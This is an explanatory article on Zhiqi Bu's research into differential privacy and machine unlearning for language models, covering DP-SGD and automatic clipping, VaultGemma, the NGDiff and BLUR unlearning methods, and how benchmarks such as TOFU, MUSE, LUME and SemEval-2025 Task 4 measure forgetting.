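# What Zhiqi Bu's research on unlearning and differential privacy offers AI safety

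## Zhiqi Bu's research and what differential privacy guarantees

Large language models keep some of the text they learn from. Their developers mostly want this, but the text can also contain personal details, copyrighted work or instructions for causing serious harm. The machine learning researcher Zhiqi Bu has worked on two methods for limiting what a model keeps, differential privacy (DP) and unlearning. DP applies during training and sets a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change the probability of producing any particular model. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material.

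Bu completed a doctorate in applied mathematics at the University of Pennsylvania in 2021 and joined Amazon in 2022, where Bu's work included pretraining the company's Nova language models. In January 2026, Bu's homepage listed a current position at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and described the research as mainly about optimization, meaning the procedures that train a model. Nearly all the papers have several authors, and most are about making private training more efficient and accurate.

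### Training, memorization and deletion

A language model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn a stretch of text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the actual next token. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves all the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. The simplest version of this procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Pretraining runs the procedure on a huge, general collection of text, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, more specific one.

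A language model lowers its loss mostly by learning what many examples share, such as grammar or well-known facts. But it can also lower its loss on a single web page by giving high probability to a phone number that appears nowhere else. A model that has memorized the number in this way can output it later. *Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that completed certain prefixes with a person's full name, phone number and email address from its training data.

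Deleting the page from the training files after training doesn't change the model's parameters. The sure way to remove its influence is to train again without it. The page belongs to the forget set, which is the data whose influence should be removed. The retain set is everything else on which the model should keep its performance, and a model trained again without the forget set is called the retrained model. Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, call retraining for each deletion request prohibitively expensive for large language models. One way to reduce the expense is the SISA method, which splits the data into shards and trains one model per shard so that a deletion affects only one model, but it has to store many checkpoints and combine the answers of many models. Most unlearning research, including the methods NGDiff and BLUR that Bu worked on, instead edits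 the existing model and uses the retrained model as the standard of success.

### The definition and what it rules out

DP approaches the problem from the other end, by limiting in advance what any one record could have contributed. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many different models, some more probable than others. Take two datasets S and S′ that differ by one record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible trained models,

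P[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values make it stronger. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which the bound on the ratio fails, and researchers usually keep it below one divided by the number of records. With delta near zero and epsilon at 2, including one record can make any outcome at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable.

That ratio limits how well membership inference can work, meaning any test for whether a given text was in the training data. Let E be the set of models for which the test returns "yes". The probability of E is the test's false positive rate if the text was absent, and the share of members (texts that were in the data) it catches if the text was present. So a test with 1% false positives catches at most about 7.4% of members, regardless of who designs it or how much computing power they have. With 10%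 false positives, the limit rises to 74%. At epsilon 8, a common setting in the research literature, e^8 is about 2,981, so the formula no longer limits a test with 1% false positives. According to Al Mahmud and colleagues, the inventors of DP recommended keeping epsilon at or below 1 and regarded values above 10 as too weak to provide effective protection.

The guarantee also applies to one record at a time. When datasets differ by several records, the allowed ratio multiplies with each one. Ten records at epsilon 2 therefore have a joint epsilon of 20, which allows a ratio of about 485 million (delta grows too). At that ratio, the guarantee doesn't limit how far a 1% probability could rise.

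DP can therefore protect a fact found in one record but not knowledge repeated across many. It was designed to protect information like a patient's diagnosis in a single file. It doesn't protect the steps of a chemical synthesis that appear in fifty textbooks, since removing any one textbook would hardly change what the model learns. A model that could learn nothing from many records in agreement would be useless, so this limit isn't a defect of the mathematics.

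### How DP-SGD works

The standard algorithm, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, is DP-SGD. At each step the software draws a random batch, including every record independently with a small probability p. It then computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch, where ordinary training needs only their sum. If a record's gradient is longer than a threshold R, the software shortens it to length R. This is clipping, and it ensures that no single record can shift the sum by more than R. Finally the software adds random Gaussian noise, scaled to R by a noise multiplier σ, and updates the parameters with the result:

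noisy gradient = Σ gᵢ · min(R / ‖gᵢ‖, 1) + σR · N(0, I)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of record i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, and N(0, I) is standard normal noise in every coordinate. Without clipping, an unusual record could produce a gradient too large for any fixed amount of noise to hide. Noise is still needed after clipping because an observer could otherwise find a record's contribution by comparing the sums with and without it.

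Each step leaks a little information, and privacy accounting adds up the leakage. An accountant program takes the noise multiplier, the sampling probability, the number of steps and delta, and returns epsilon. In practice, developers choose epsilon first and solve for the noise multiplier. Once training ends, the guarantee holds whatever people do to the model, as long as they don't use the protected data again.

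### What Bu and co-authors changed

DP-SGD has a reputation for being awkward, slow and inaccurate, and Bu's best-known papers with co-authors take up these complaints one by one.

The awkward part is the threshold R. An accountant can work out the noise from the privacy budget, but nobody can work out R that way, and a poor choice is ruinous. In an image-classification experiment that Bu and colleagues reproduced, doubling R cut accuracy from 45% to 31%, and quadrupling it left 0.1%. They noticed that the best results with large models usually came at very small values of R. There, clipping shortens a large share of the gradients to the same length, and R does little except rescale the update, which the learning rate (the size of the training step) already does. So they removed it:

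standard clipping factor: min(R / ‖gᵢ‖, 1)

automatic clipping factor: 1 / (‖gᵢ‖ + γ), with γ = 0.01

The small constant γ keeps longer gradients slightly longer after clipping. Without it, every gradient would come out at exactly the same length, so gradients from two classes of examples could cancel and stall training short of a solution. The privacy guarantee is unchanged, because no record can contribute a gradient longer than 1. Bu and colleagues estimate that automatic clipping reduces the work of tuning by a factor of five. On a sentiment-classification task at epsilon 3, RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, reached 92.3% accuracy with automatic clipping, 91.9% with standard clipping and 94.5% without privacy.

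The slowness comes from the separate gradients, since storing one for every record takes a great deal of memory. Ghost clipping finds the length of each gradient without building the gradient, but it has to run back-propagation, the backward pass through the network that computes gradients, twice. In *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022), Bu, Wang and colleagues remove the second pass. Their book-keeping method saves the intermediate quantities from the first pass, works out the clipping factors, and reuses the saved quantities to assemble the clipped sum. On a large version of GPT-2, this took less than 1% more memory than ordinary training and ran at 0.83 times its speed. The method computes the same update as before, so accuracy does not change. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025), by other researchers,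 uses the method through fastDP, the open-source library that Bu's team released.

Accuracy has been the stubborn problem, at least for pretraining. The tables in *Automatic Clipping* show the gap on a task of writing restaurant descriptions, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with human-written text. At epsilon 3, GPT-2 scored 61 when private fine-tuning started from the publicly pretrained model and 15 when private training started from scratch. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, trace the difference to a single term that slows private training down:

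σ² · tr(H) / (B · c²)

B is the batch size, c the average clipping factor, and tr(H) the total curvature of the loss around the current parameters. Noise pushes the parameters in random directions, which raises the loss more where it curves sharply. In their measurements on an image model, curvature rose within the first five epochs (passes through the data) of pretraining and stayed high until about the fortieth, whereas in fine-tuning it fell quickly. Bigger batches shrink the term but also mean fewer steps for a fixed amount of data.

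They therefore trained on public data until the model was past the sharply curved stretch, and only then switched to DP. With about 10% of the images public, a vision model reached 41.5% accuracy at epsilon 8 on a classification task with some 11,000 categories; the best non-private models reach about 47%. The team also ran a membership inference attack, which was right 51.3% of the time on this model and 53.8% on a version without DP. Because the attack did little better than chance even without DP, we can't learn much from it about how well DP protects the data.

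The public portion of the training data has no privacy guarantee. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, warn that advertising models as "private" after pretraining on web data could cause harm and erode trust in DP, since text on the open web can be sensitive. They also doubt that standard benchmarks measure how well such models work in sensitive fields that the public web covers poorly. These concerns apply to nearly all private fine-tuning of language models, regardless of the clipping algorithm.

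dblp's *Zhiqi Bu*, a bibliography page, lists two further DP papers from 2023 that bear on reliability. Bu, Hua Wang, Zongyu Dai and Qi Long studied calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. As *Automatic Clipping* describes the method, they proposed dropping overlong gradients altogether instead of shortening them, in order to reduce the miscalibration of DP classifiers. The other paper, by Bu and Yuan Zhang, concerns adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs that someone has altered to fool it. Its thesis is its title, *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*.

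### DP language models since VaultGemma

Google has since pretrained a language model with DP from the first step, with no public phase. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that was, at its release, the largest open-weight model with such a guarantee. The guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about one in ten billion. Each update averaged the gradients of roughly 518,000 text sequences to dilute the noise, and training took 100,000 updates on 2,048 specialised chips.

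The team then tested VaultGemma for memorization by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50, exactly or nearly. It never did, while Google's earlier Gemma models, which were trained without differential privacy, all did so at a detectable rate.

The record in this guarantee is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is narrower than a person or a document. Long documents span several sequences. Some documents entered the training mixture up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. For a short document with seven copies, the joint epsilon is 14 and the allowed ratio is about 1.2 million.

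Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma much less capable. Sinha and colleagues describe it as comparable in usefulness to non-private models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%, against 40% for the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size and 6% for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement, DP noise also makes training less stable and increases the batch size and computation needed.

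A year later, in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) examined what models write when they lack knowledge. They had models write encyclopedia articles, split each article into single claims and checked these automatically against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. The larger GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma, at 39.1%, although its training data predated the articles. No baseline matches VaultGemma exactly, since Gemma 3 had different training data and the Gemma 2 model that shares VaultGemma's data has twice its parameters. But that Gemma 2 model scored 50.3%, close to Gemma 3, so the gap probably isn't due to the choice of baseline.

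Private fine-tuning had a milder effect. On articles about AI products that postdate the base model, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J scored 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.8% at epsilon 16. At epsilon 8 it scored 31.6%, slightly below its 32.9% before any fine-tuning. Knowledge from pretraining survived. Ramesh and colleagues found that DP spreads the model's probability over more candidate words and, on unfamiliar material, also ranks wrong continuations higher. A model that has failed to learn a fact often states a false one instead of leaving it out.

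They also tested how often a fact must recur before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At epsilon 30 it needed 60 appearances per epoch, and at epsilon 13 or below it learned none, even after 900 exposures. This is consistent with the point about repeated knowledge. DP does not guarantee that a model won't learn repeated facts, but the noise may still prevent it. How often that happens depends on scale. The experiment used thirty facts and a small model, whereas VaultGemma, with half a million sequences in each update, learned some common knowledge at epsilon 2.

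Much of the practical work in 2026 concerns fine-tuning, where the losses are smaller. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies DP to a code-completion model that learns from private code. Sinha's *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026) presents a workflow for companies to fine-tune Gemma models on their own data using the software library behind VaultGemma.

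### Certified unlearning

DP also gives unlearning a formal standard. Because training is random, there is no single retrained model to match, only a distribution of models that retraining could have produced. Unlearning is certified if its result is provably close to that distribution. Write D for the full data, F for the forget set and U for the unlearning procedure. Then for every set E of models,

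P[U(M(D), F) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D without F) ∈ E] + δ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. This is the DP inequality with the retrained model on one side. A model trained with DP therefore meets the condition for any single record before anyone has done any unlearning. For larger forget sets the epsilons add up as before, and the model pays for the guarantee in accuracy from the start, whether or not a deletion request ever arrives.

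DP2Unlearning is designed to avoid that permanent loss. Al Mahmud and colleagues first train a base model under DP and store it. They then fine-tune a copy on the unprotected data to recover accuracy, and users get this copy. When a deletion request arrives, they discard the copy and fine-tune the stored base again on the retain set only. The forgotten records can influence the new model only through the base, which was trained under DP. Besides DP-SGD, they tried protecting the text itself by randomly replacing revealing phrases with similar ones before training.

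The tests used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, with two models, Phi (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion). After forgetting 5% of the data (the forget set) at epsilon 1, the DP-SGD version of Phi had a utility score of 0.51, compared with 0.54 for the retrained model, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two models' answers on the forget set. The same test did find a significant difference from the retrained model for four common approximate methods.

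Each deletion took about half as many epochs as retraining but required more work beforehand. Preparing Phi with DP-SGD took 91 minutes instead of 34, and the team's hardware couldn't run DP-SGD on Llama 2. This was for only a small add-on dataset. A developer who wanted the same guarantee for all of a model's training data would have to pretrain the model under DP, as Google did.

The guarantee covers single records, and each fictitious author accounts for twenty of them. At epsilon 1 per record, forgetting one author has a joint epsilon of 20, and the smallest forget set in the experiments contained two authors. The evidence that whole authors were forgotten is therefore empirical, like the evidence for the approximate methods. Forgetting may also have worked so well because the DP base model seems to have learned very little about the authors. On a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the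 correct answers, the DP base version of Phi scored 0.42, slightly less than the 0.45 that Phi scored before training on the dataset.

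## How the unlearning methods NGDiff and BLUR work

NGDiff and BLUR are rules for choosing the direction of the next training step, and each addresses problems found in simpler rules. Unlike DP2Unlearning, they don't need a private base model prepared in advance. Both came from Amazon's AGI group and its university partners. Bu and Xiaomeng Jin contributed equally to NGDiff, and Bu is the third of BLUR's nine authors.

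### Gradient ascent and the weighted difference

L_F is the model's loss on the forget set and L_R is its loss on the retain set, with gradients g_F and g_R. The original training lowered both losses. Gradient ascent raises L_F again by adding η·g_F to the parameters at each step, where η is the learning rate, so the model gives the forget texts less and less probability.

Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point. The loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, so it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show with a small classifier that the gradient keeps its full size even for an example the model no longer predicts, so each further step moves the parameters about as far as the last one. When they had a model forget 1% of TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, gradient ascent came closest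 to the retrained model at the sixth step and then got rapidly worse. If gradient ascent keeps running, the model eventually produces gibberish.

The usual repair is to train on the retain set at the same time. Gradient difference combines the two gradients with a fixed weight c between 0 and 1:

θ ← θ − η · [c · g_R − (1 − c) · g_F]

Choosing c is difficult because a weight that works for one model can fail for another of similar size. In *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried three values on five language models that had learned all of TOFU and then had to forget 10% of it. They measured verbatim memorization by giving the model the start of a forget text and scoring, from 0 to 1, how much its continuation overlapped with the original. With c = 0.5, Phi-1.5 scored 0.027, but Mistral-7B scored 0.945. With c = 0.9, Phi-1.5 still scored 0.805, while Falcon-1B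 dropped to 0.041.

A step along the difference can make the model worse on the retain set, as an invented model with two parameters shows. Let g_R = (1, 0) and g_F = (8, 6), so the forget gradient is ten times as long. For a small step, a loss changes by −η times the dot product of its gradient and the update. With equal weights (dropping the common factor of one half), the update is (1, 0) − (8, 6) = (−7, −6). L_F rises by 92η, as intended, but L_R also rises, by 7η, even though the update includes the retain gradient.

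Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, changes the forget loss instead. It multiplies each example's gradient by

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β)

where π is the probability the model now gives the forget answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning, and β is a setting, often 0.1. W starts at 1, which makes the first step the same as gradient ascent, and shrinks as the answer becomes improbable. If every token in a 100-token answer has become half as probable, W is about 0.002 and the example has almost no further effect. In a logistic regression model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the parameters drift with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO, and in direct proportion to it under gradient ascent. NPO still did best with a retain term, and somebody still had to choose the weight. Raising it from 0 to 2 improved both utility and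 forgetting, but raising it to 5 hurt forgetting.

### NGDiff

NGDiff, short for normalized gradient difference, scales both gradients to length one before subtracting:

update = g_R / |g_R| − g_F / |g_F|

For the two-parameter model this gives (1, 0) − (0.8, 0.6) = (0.2, −0.6). L_R now falls by 0.2η and L_F rises by 2η, so both objectives improve. This follows from the dot products of the update with the two gradients. With g_R it is |g_R|(1 − cos φ), which is never negative, and with g_F it is −|g_F|(1 − cos φ), which is never positive, where φ is the angle between the gradients. Both shrink toward zero when the gradients point in nearly the same direction, so NGDiff makes slow progress when the losses on the forget and retain texts depend on the parameters in much the same way.

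The argument holds only for small steps, because the loss functions are curved. NGDiff therefore resets its learning rate every ten steps. The software measures the retain loss at the current parameters and one step forward and back along the update, fits a quadratic curve through the three values, and takes the step length at which the curve is lowest. It leaves out the forget loss, since the best step for a loss that should rise would be infinitely long. The extra measurements add about 7% to the computation. On Phi-1.5, utility after unlearning was 0.75 with the automatic rate and 0.61 with the best hand-picked one.

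The table gives verbatim memorization on the forget set, then utility, measured as overlap with the correct answers on the retain set. Before unlearning, all five models scored about 1 on both.

| Model | Gradient difference, c = 0.5 | NPO | NGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.027 / 0.308 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.024 / 0.747 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.001 / 0.305 | 0.017 / 0.114 | 0.021 / 0.428 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.001 / 0.250 | 0.031 / 0.136 | 0.046 / 0.792 |
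| Llama2-7B | 0.011 / 0.324 | 0.709 / 0.682 | 0.002 / 0.724 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.945 / 0.944 | 0.385 / 0.341 | 0.009 / 0.996 |

On Llama2-7B, NGDiff cut memorization from 1.000 to 0.002 and utility from 1.000 to 0.724. Of the methods compared here, only NGDiff made all five models forget reliably without removing most of the utility of four of them. The comparison with NPO is somewhat unfair because the NPO formula that Bu and colleagues give has no retain term.

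A bigger gap is that the table has no retrained model. A retrained model wouldn't score zero, since even a wrong answer about an unknown author shares words with the right one. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.41 for a retrained Llama model with one billion parameters on TOFU's smallest forget set. The comparison is rough because the model and forget set differ from those in the table, but 0.002 looks like over-unlearning.

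NGDiff did worse with small models on news articles. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark with two collections, BBC articles (MUSE-News) and the Harry Potter books (MUSE-Books). On MUSE-News, NGDiff reduced Phi-1.5's utility from 0.372 to 0.001 and Falcon-1B's from 0.386 to 0.025. Gradient difference with c = 0.9 reduced them only to 0.277 and 0.214. So a guarantee that each small step improves both losses didn't prevent utility from collapsing. One likely reason is that the guarantee covers plain gradient steps, while the experiments used Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter. Each step also used only a batch of the data, and can improve the loss on that batch while worsening it elsewhere.

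### BLUR

NGDiff treats forgetting and retaining as equally important. Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, argue that they aren't, because if a privacy law requires deletion, good performance elsewhere doesn't make up for incomplete deletion. They also tracked the gradients while running NPO with a retain term on MUSE-News. The forgetting and retaining gradients mostly conflicted, and the combined update kept switching between favouring one objective and the other.

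BLUR (bi-level unlearning) puts the goals in order:

minimize r(θ) among those θ that minimize f(θ)

Here r is the retain loss, and f is a forget objective that unlearning should make small, such as −L_F or the NPO loss. The paper illustrates BLUR with a single parameter θ, using f(θ) = |θ − 1| + |θ + 1| and r(θ) = (θ − 2)². Any θ from −1 to 1 minimizes f, and BLUR chooses the one with the lowest r, which is θ = 1. Minimizing the weighted sum r + λf instead gives θ = 2 − λ when λ is below 1, and θ = 1 when λ is 1 or more. The example therefore shows that a weighted sum is sensitive to its weight, but not that it must fail.

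The update BLUR uses at each step is

u = γ∇f + ∇r − (⟨∇f, ∇r⟩ / |∇f|²) ∇f

The last two terms are the retain gradient minus its component along the forget gradient. This remainder has no first-order effect on f, so f falls at a rate set by the weight γ and the size of f's gradient.

In the two-parameter model, with −L_F as the forget objective, ∇f is (−8, −6). The retain gradient (1, 0) has a component of (0.64, 0.48) along ∇f, and removing it leaves (0.36, −0.48). The update is then γ(−8, −6) + (0.36, −0.48), which improves the retain loss only if γ is below 0.045. At γ = 1, the value the team used on MUSE, the retain loss rises by 7.64η, slightly more than the 7η of the plain difference, because BLUR removes the component that opposed the forget gradient and so protected the retain set. Real gradients have other proportions, and NPO's shrink during unlearning, but the example shows that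 BLUR puts forgetting ahead of retention.

The team tested BLUR-NPO, the version with the NPO forget loss, on TOFU with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. TOFU tests whether the unlearned model differs from the retrained one, and a p-value above 0.05 counts as no significant difference. When the model had to forget 10% of the data, the p-value was 0.91 for BLUR-NPO, 0.08 for NPO with a retain term and practically zero for gradient difference. Utility was 0.55 for BLUR-NPO, 0.51 for NPO and 0.59 for the retrained model. A p-value doesn't measure distance, so these results don't show how much closer BLUR-NPO came to the retrained model than NPO did.

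### Over-unlearning on news articles

The MUSE-News results for Llama2-7B allow a fuller comparison. The first three columns show overlap with the correct text or answer, from 0 to 100. The ideal privacy leak is 0.

| Model | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge of forget set | Knowledge of retain set | Privacy leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
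| NPO | 0.0 | 43.9 | 37.5 | 109.4 |
| NGDiff | 0.0 | 35.7 | 41.8 | 109.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.0 | 29.0 | 46.7 | 109.5 |

BLUR-NPO kept the most knowledge of the retain set of the three methods, though it still scored 8.3 points below retraining. The knowledge column matters because a model can stop reproducing an article's text and still answer questions about its content. When asked who had defended a plan for rape trials without juries, the NGDiff and NPO models still correctly named Scotland's first minister, while the BLUR-NPO model answered "100% of lawyers surveyed". Reisizadeh and colleagues tuned BLUR's settings by grid search but took many of the competitors' settings from earlier papers, which may account for part of its lead. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran BLUR-NPO on MUSE-Books, it scored 0.742 on their combined measure, slightly below SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, which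 scored 0.753.

The privacy-leak score comes from a membership inference test that pairs each forget article with each BBC article the model never saw. The test measures the share of pairs in which the model assigns the forget article a lower probability than the BBC article. This share should be about half. It is 0.47 for the retrained model and close to 0 before unlearning, because the model then assigns the forget articles high probability. The score is the percentage difference from the retrained model's share, so a score of 109.5 means that the forget article is now less probable in about 98 of 100 pairs.

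Lee and colleagues call this over-unlearning, and accept only scores between −5 and 5. Someone who wants to know whether an article was in the training data can look for text to which the model assigns an unusually low probability. The model could not treat these articles so differently from others by the same broadcaster unless its parameters still carried information about which articles it learned from. On MUSE-Books, BLUR-NPO scored −22.6, below the accepted range, although it scored 0.0 for both verbatim memorization and knowledge of the forget set.

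### What the theorems prove

Bu and colleagues prove that if training and the weighting of the two gradients both converge, the final model is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model improves one loss without worsening the other. The proof assumes that training ends at the global minimum of a weighted sum of the losses. They acknowledge in a footnote that training can't always reach a global minimum. One may not even exist, because the sum includes −L_F, which can fall without limit. Pareto optimality also doesn't imply forgetting, since, as they point out, a model that has perfectly memorized both sets is Pareto optimal too.

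BLUR's convergence theorem assumes that the losses and gradients are bounded and that the gradients change smoothly. Then, with a suitable learning rate, the average squared length of the forget gradient over T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. A gradient of zero means the method can find no further improvement nearby, which can happen at a poor solution as well as at the best one. The retain loss has no upper limit in general, so the assumption of bounded losses can hold only while training stays in a region where the retain loss is bounded.

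Both theorems concern losses on particular texts, and two models with equal losses can store very different things, so neither theorem limits the information left in the parameters. Certified unlearning bounds the probability of every outcome in terms of its probability under retraining. Retraining would almost never produce a model that scores 0.98 on the membership test, so with a small epsilon and delta, certified unlearning would almost never produce one either. The theorems for NGDiff and BLUR don't rule out such a model, and both methods produced one on MUSE-News. The NGDiff paper warns that complete removal "cannot always be guaranteed".

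### Putting retention first

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, reverse BLUR's order and make retention the primary goal. Their method, SAGO, compares the gradients of the retain loss and the forget objective one parameter at a time. It uses the retain entry where the signs conflict and the forget entry elsewhere. For a retain gradient of (1, 0) and a forget gradient of (−8, −6), the update is (1, −6), which lowers the retain loss by η and the forget objective by 28η. No entry of the update has the opposite sign to the matching entry of the retain gradient, but the forget objective can rise. If the forget gradient were (−8, −2), the update would be (1, −2) and would raise the forget objective by 4η.

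In one test, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget 50 famous people. Adding SAGO to NPO with a retain term lowered its score on those people from 8.9 to 5.4 and raised its score on related knowledge from 13.1 to 41.7, still well below the 85.1 it scored before unlearning. Xiao and colleagues also report that, on the hazardous biology task, SAGO scored slightly higher than BLUR on general-knowledge questions, 54.1% against 53.5%. However, BLUR's own paper reports 57.0% for BLUR with the same forget loss.

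Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also prioritize retention. Their method, BLADE, takes several steps to reduce the retain loss before each small forgetting step. They argue that a two-level method with forgetting in the inner loop takes many destructive steps in a row before correcting them. This criticism applies more to BLUR's formulation than to its algorithm, which combines the forget and retain gradients in every step.

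Whichever goal comes first, the method needs a threshold for when it has forgotten enough. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, observe that weighted sums and BLUR both lack one. They minimize the retain loss subject to L_F ≥ α, a threshold the developer chooses. While the forget loss is below α, the pressure to forget builds up. Once it reaches α, the pressure eases and can fall to zero, after which the model trains only on the retain set. This could prevent over-unlearning, provided α is about right. The ideal α would be the retrained model's loss on the forget set, but a developer who had that model wouldn't need to unlearn anything. The original model's loss on similar text it wasn't trained on might serve as a substitute.

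## How forgetting is tested and how removed knowledge returns

Neither TOFU nor MUSE covers personal details such as phone numbers. *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025), which has nine authors including Bu, introduced a benchmark that does. It has 1,387 short documents in three tasks: 393 stories written by a language model, 405 biographies of invented people with birthdays, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and addresses, and 589 real biographies from Wikipedia. About half of each task's documents are in the forget set and the rest are in the retain set. The first two tasks use invented documents so that a model could not have learned their contents elsewhere. A model trained to forget the Harry Potter novels, for example, may still know the plot from Wikipedia.

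The team fine-tuned two versions of OLMo, a language model with public training data, until they had memorized every document. The versions have one billion (1B) and seven billion (7B) parameters. After unlearning, the team runs four tests. The regurgitation test measures verbatim memorization on a scale from 0 to 1. The knowledge test scores the model's answers to questions, counting only exact answers as correct. The membership inference test compares real biographies from the forget set with similar ones that were not in the fine-tuning data. The utility test measures accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives about 25%.

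None of the five baseline methods made the model forget the forget set while keeping the retain set. On the 7B model, gradient ascent and gradient difference drove both the regurgitation and knowledge scores to zero on both sets, although gradient difference later regained some of the retain set. NPO did less damage, but after ten epochs the membership test could still pick out the forget texts, and the model could still name the Austrian painter Karl Sterrer, whose biography it should have forgotten. With the same settings, the 1B model forgot very little. One baseline used a small second model to steer OLMo's answers away from the forget set. This preserved utility, but the membership test still succeeded because OLMo's own parameters were unchanged.

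### SemEval-2025 Task 4

*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which the same team used LUME. Twenty-four teams submitted code, and the organizers ran it on documents the teams hadn't seen. A team with access to those documents could have trained a fresh model on the retain set alone and passed it off as an unlearned model.

The final score is the average of a task score, MMLU accuracy and a membership score. The task score combines twelve results: two tests on two sets in each of three tasks. Results on the forget set count as one minus the original value, so higher is always better. The combination is a harmonic mean, which is zero if any one result is zero. For the 7B model, the organizers also required an MMLU accuracy above 0.371, three quarters of what the model scored before unlearning. The membership score is

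membership score = 1 − 2 · |AUC − 0.5|

AUC is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the forget-set biography than to the unseen one. It is 1 for a model that has memorized the forget set and 0.5 when the test does no better than chance.

The table shows selected 7B results. In *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Agrawal and Huang (2025) give the scores for the baselines and their own disqualified entry.

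| Entry | Task score | MMLU accuracy | Membership score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.275 | 0.894 | 0.711 |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.443 | 0.847 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.471 | 0.048 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.436 | 0.139 | 0.470 |
| Gradient ascent (baseline) | 0.000 | 0.269 | 0.912 | 0.394 |
| NPO (baseline) | 0.021 | 0.463 | 0.080 | 0.188 |
| JU-CSE-NLP'25 (NGDiff) | 0.000 | 0.495 | 0.000 | 0.165 |

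AILS-NTUA won with gradient difference, applied to small chunks of the forget set, each mixed with a larger amount of retain data. Its model's MMLU accuracy fell from 0.494 to 0.443, and the model produced garbage for some prompts. SHA256 had a slightly higher final score, but the organizers disqualified it because its MMLU accuracy of 0.275 was barely above guessing. The SHA256 team, Agrawal and Huang, changed only the lowest layers of the network. They suspect that their method overfitted the organizers' dataset, which was about twice the size of the public one.

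The gradient ascent baseline shows why the competition needed a utility threshold. Its final score of 0.394 was higher than the fourth-place team's 0.376, even though its task score was zero. A ruined model can score well on the membership test because it performs about equally badly on all texts.

### Two meanings of a low membership score

ZJUKLAB's membership score of 0.048 is consistent with an AUC of either 0.976 or 0.024. An AUC of 0.976 would mean that the model still assigns much higher probability to the forget texts than to unseen ones, so removal has failed. An AUC of 0.024 would mean that it assigns them much lower probability, which is over-unlearning. The organizers took the low score as a sign of incomplete removal.

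The team's own paper, *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes merging two unlearned models, one that forgot too much and one that forgot too little. In local tests the first had an AUC of 0.022, the second 0.818 and the merged model an almost ideal 0.501. The paper doesn't report an AUC for the competition, so it doesn't show whether the merged model forgot too much or too little there. The team suggests that differences between the datasets may explain the poor score. Forgetting too much seems more likely than forgetting too little, since the local model that forgot too little had a task score of only 0.659, far below the 0.944 in the competition.

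The NPO baseline got a membership score of 0.080, and ZJUKLAB's local model, which forgot too much, got 0.045. The NPO score almost certainly reflects an AUC near 0.96, because LUME found that the membership attack kept working against NPO. So two models with opposite faults got nearly the same score, and publishing the AUC itself would distinguish them.

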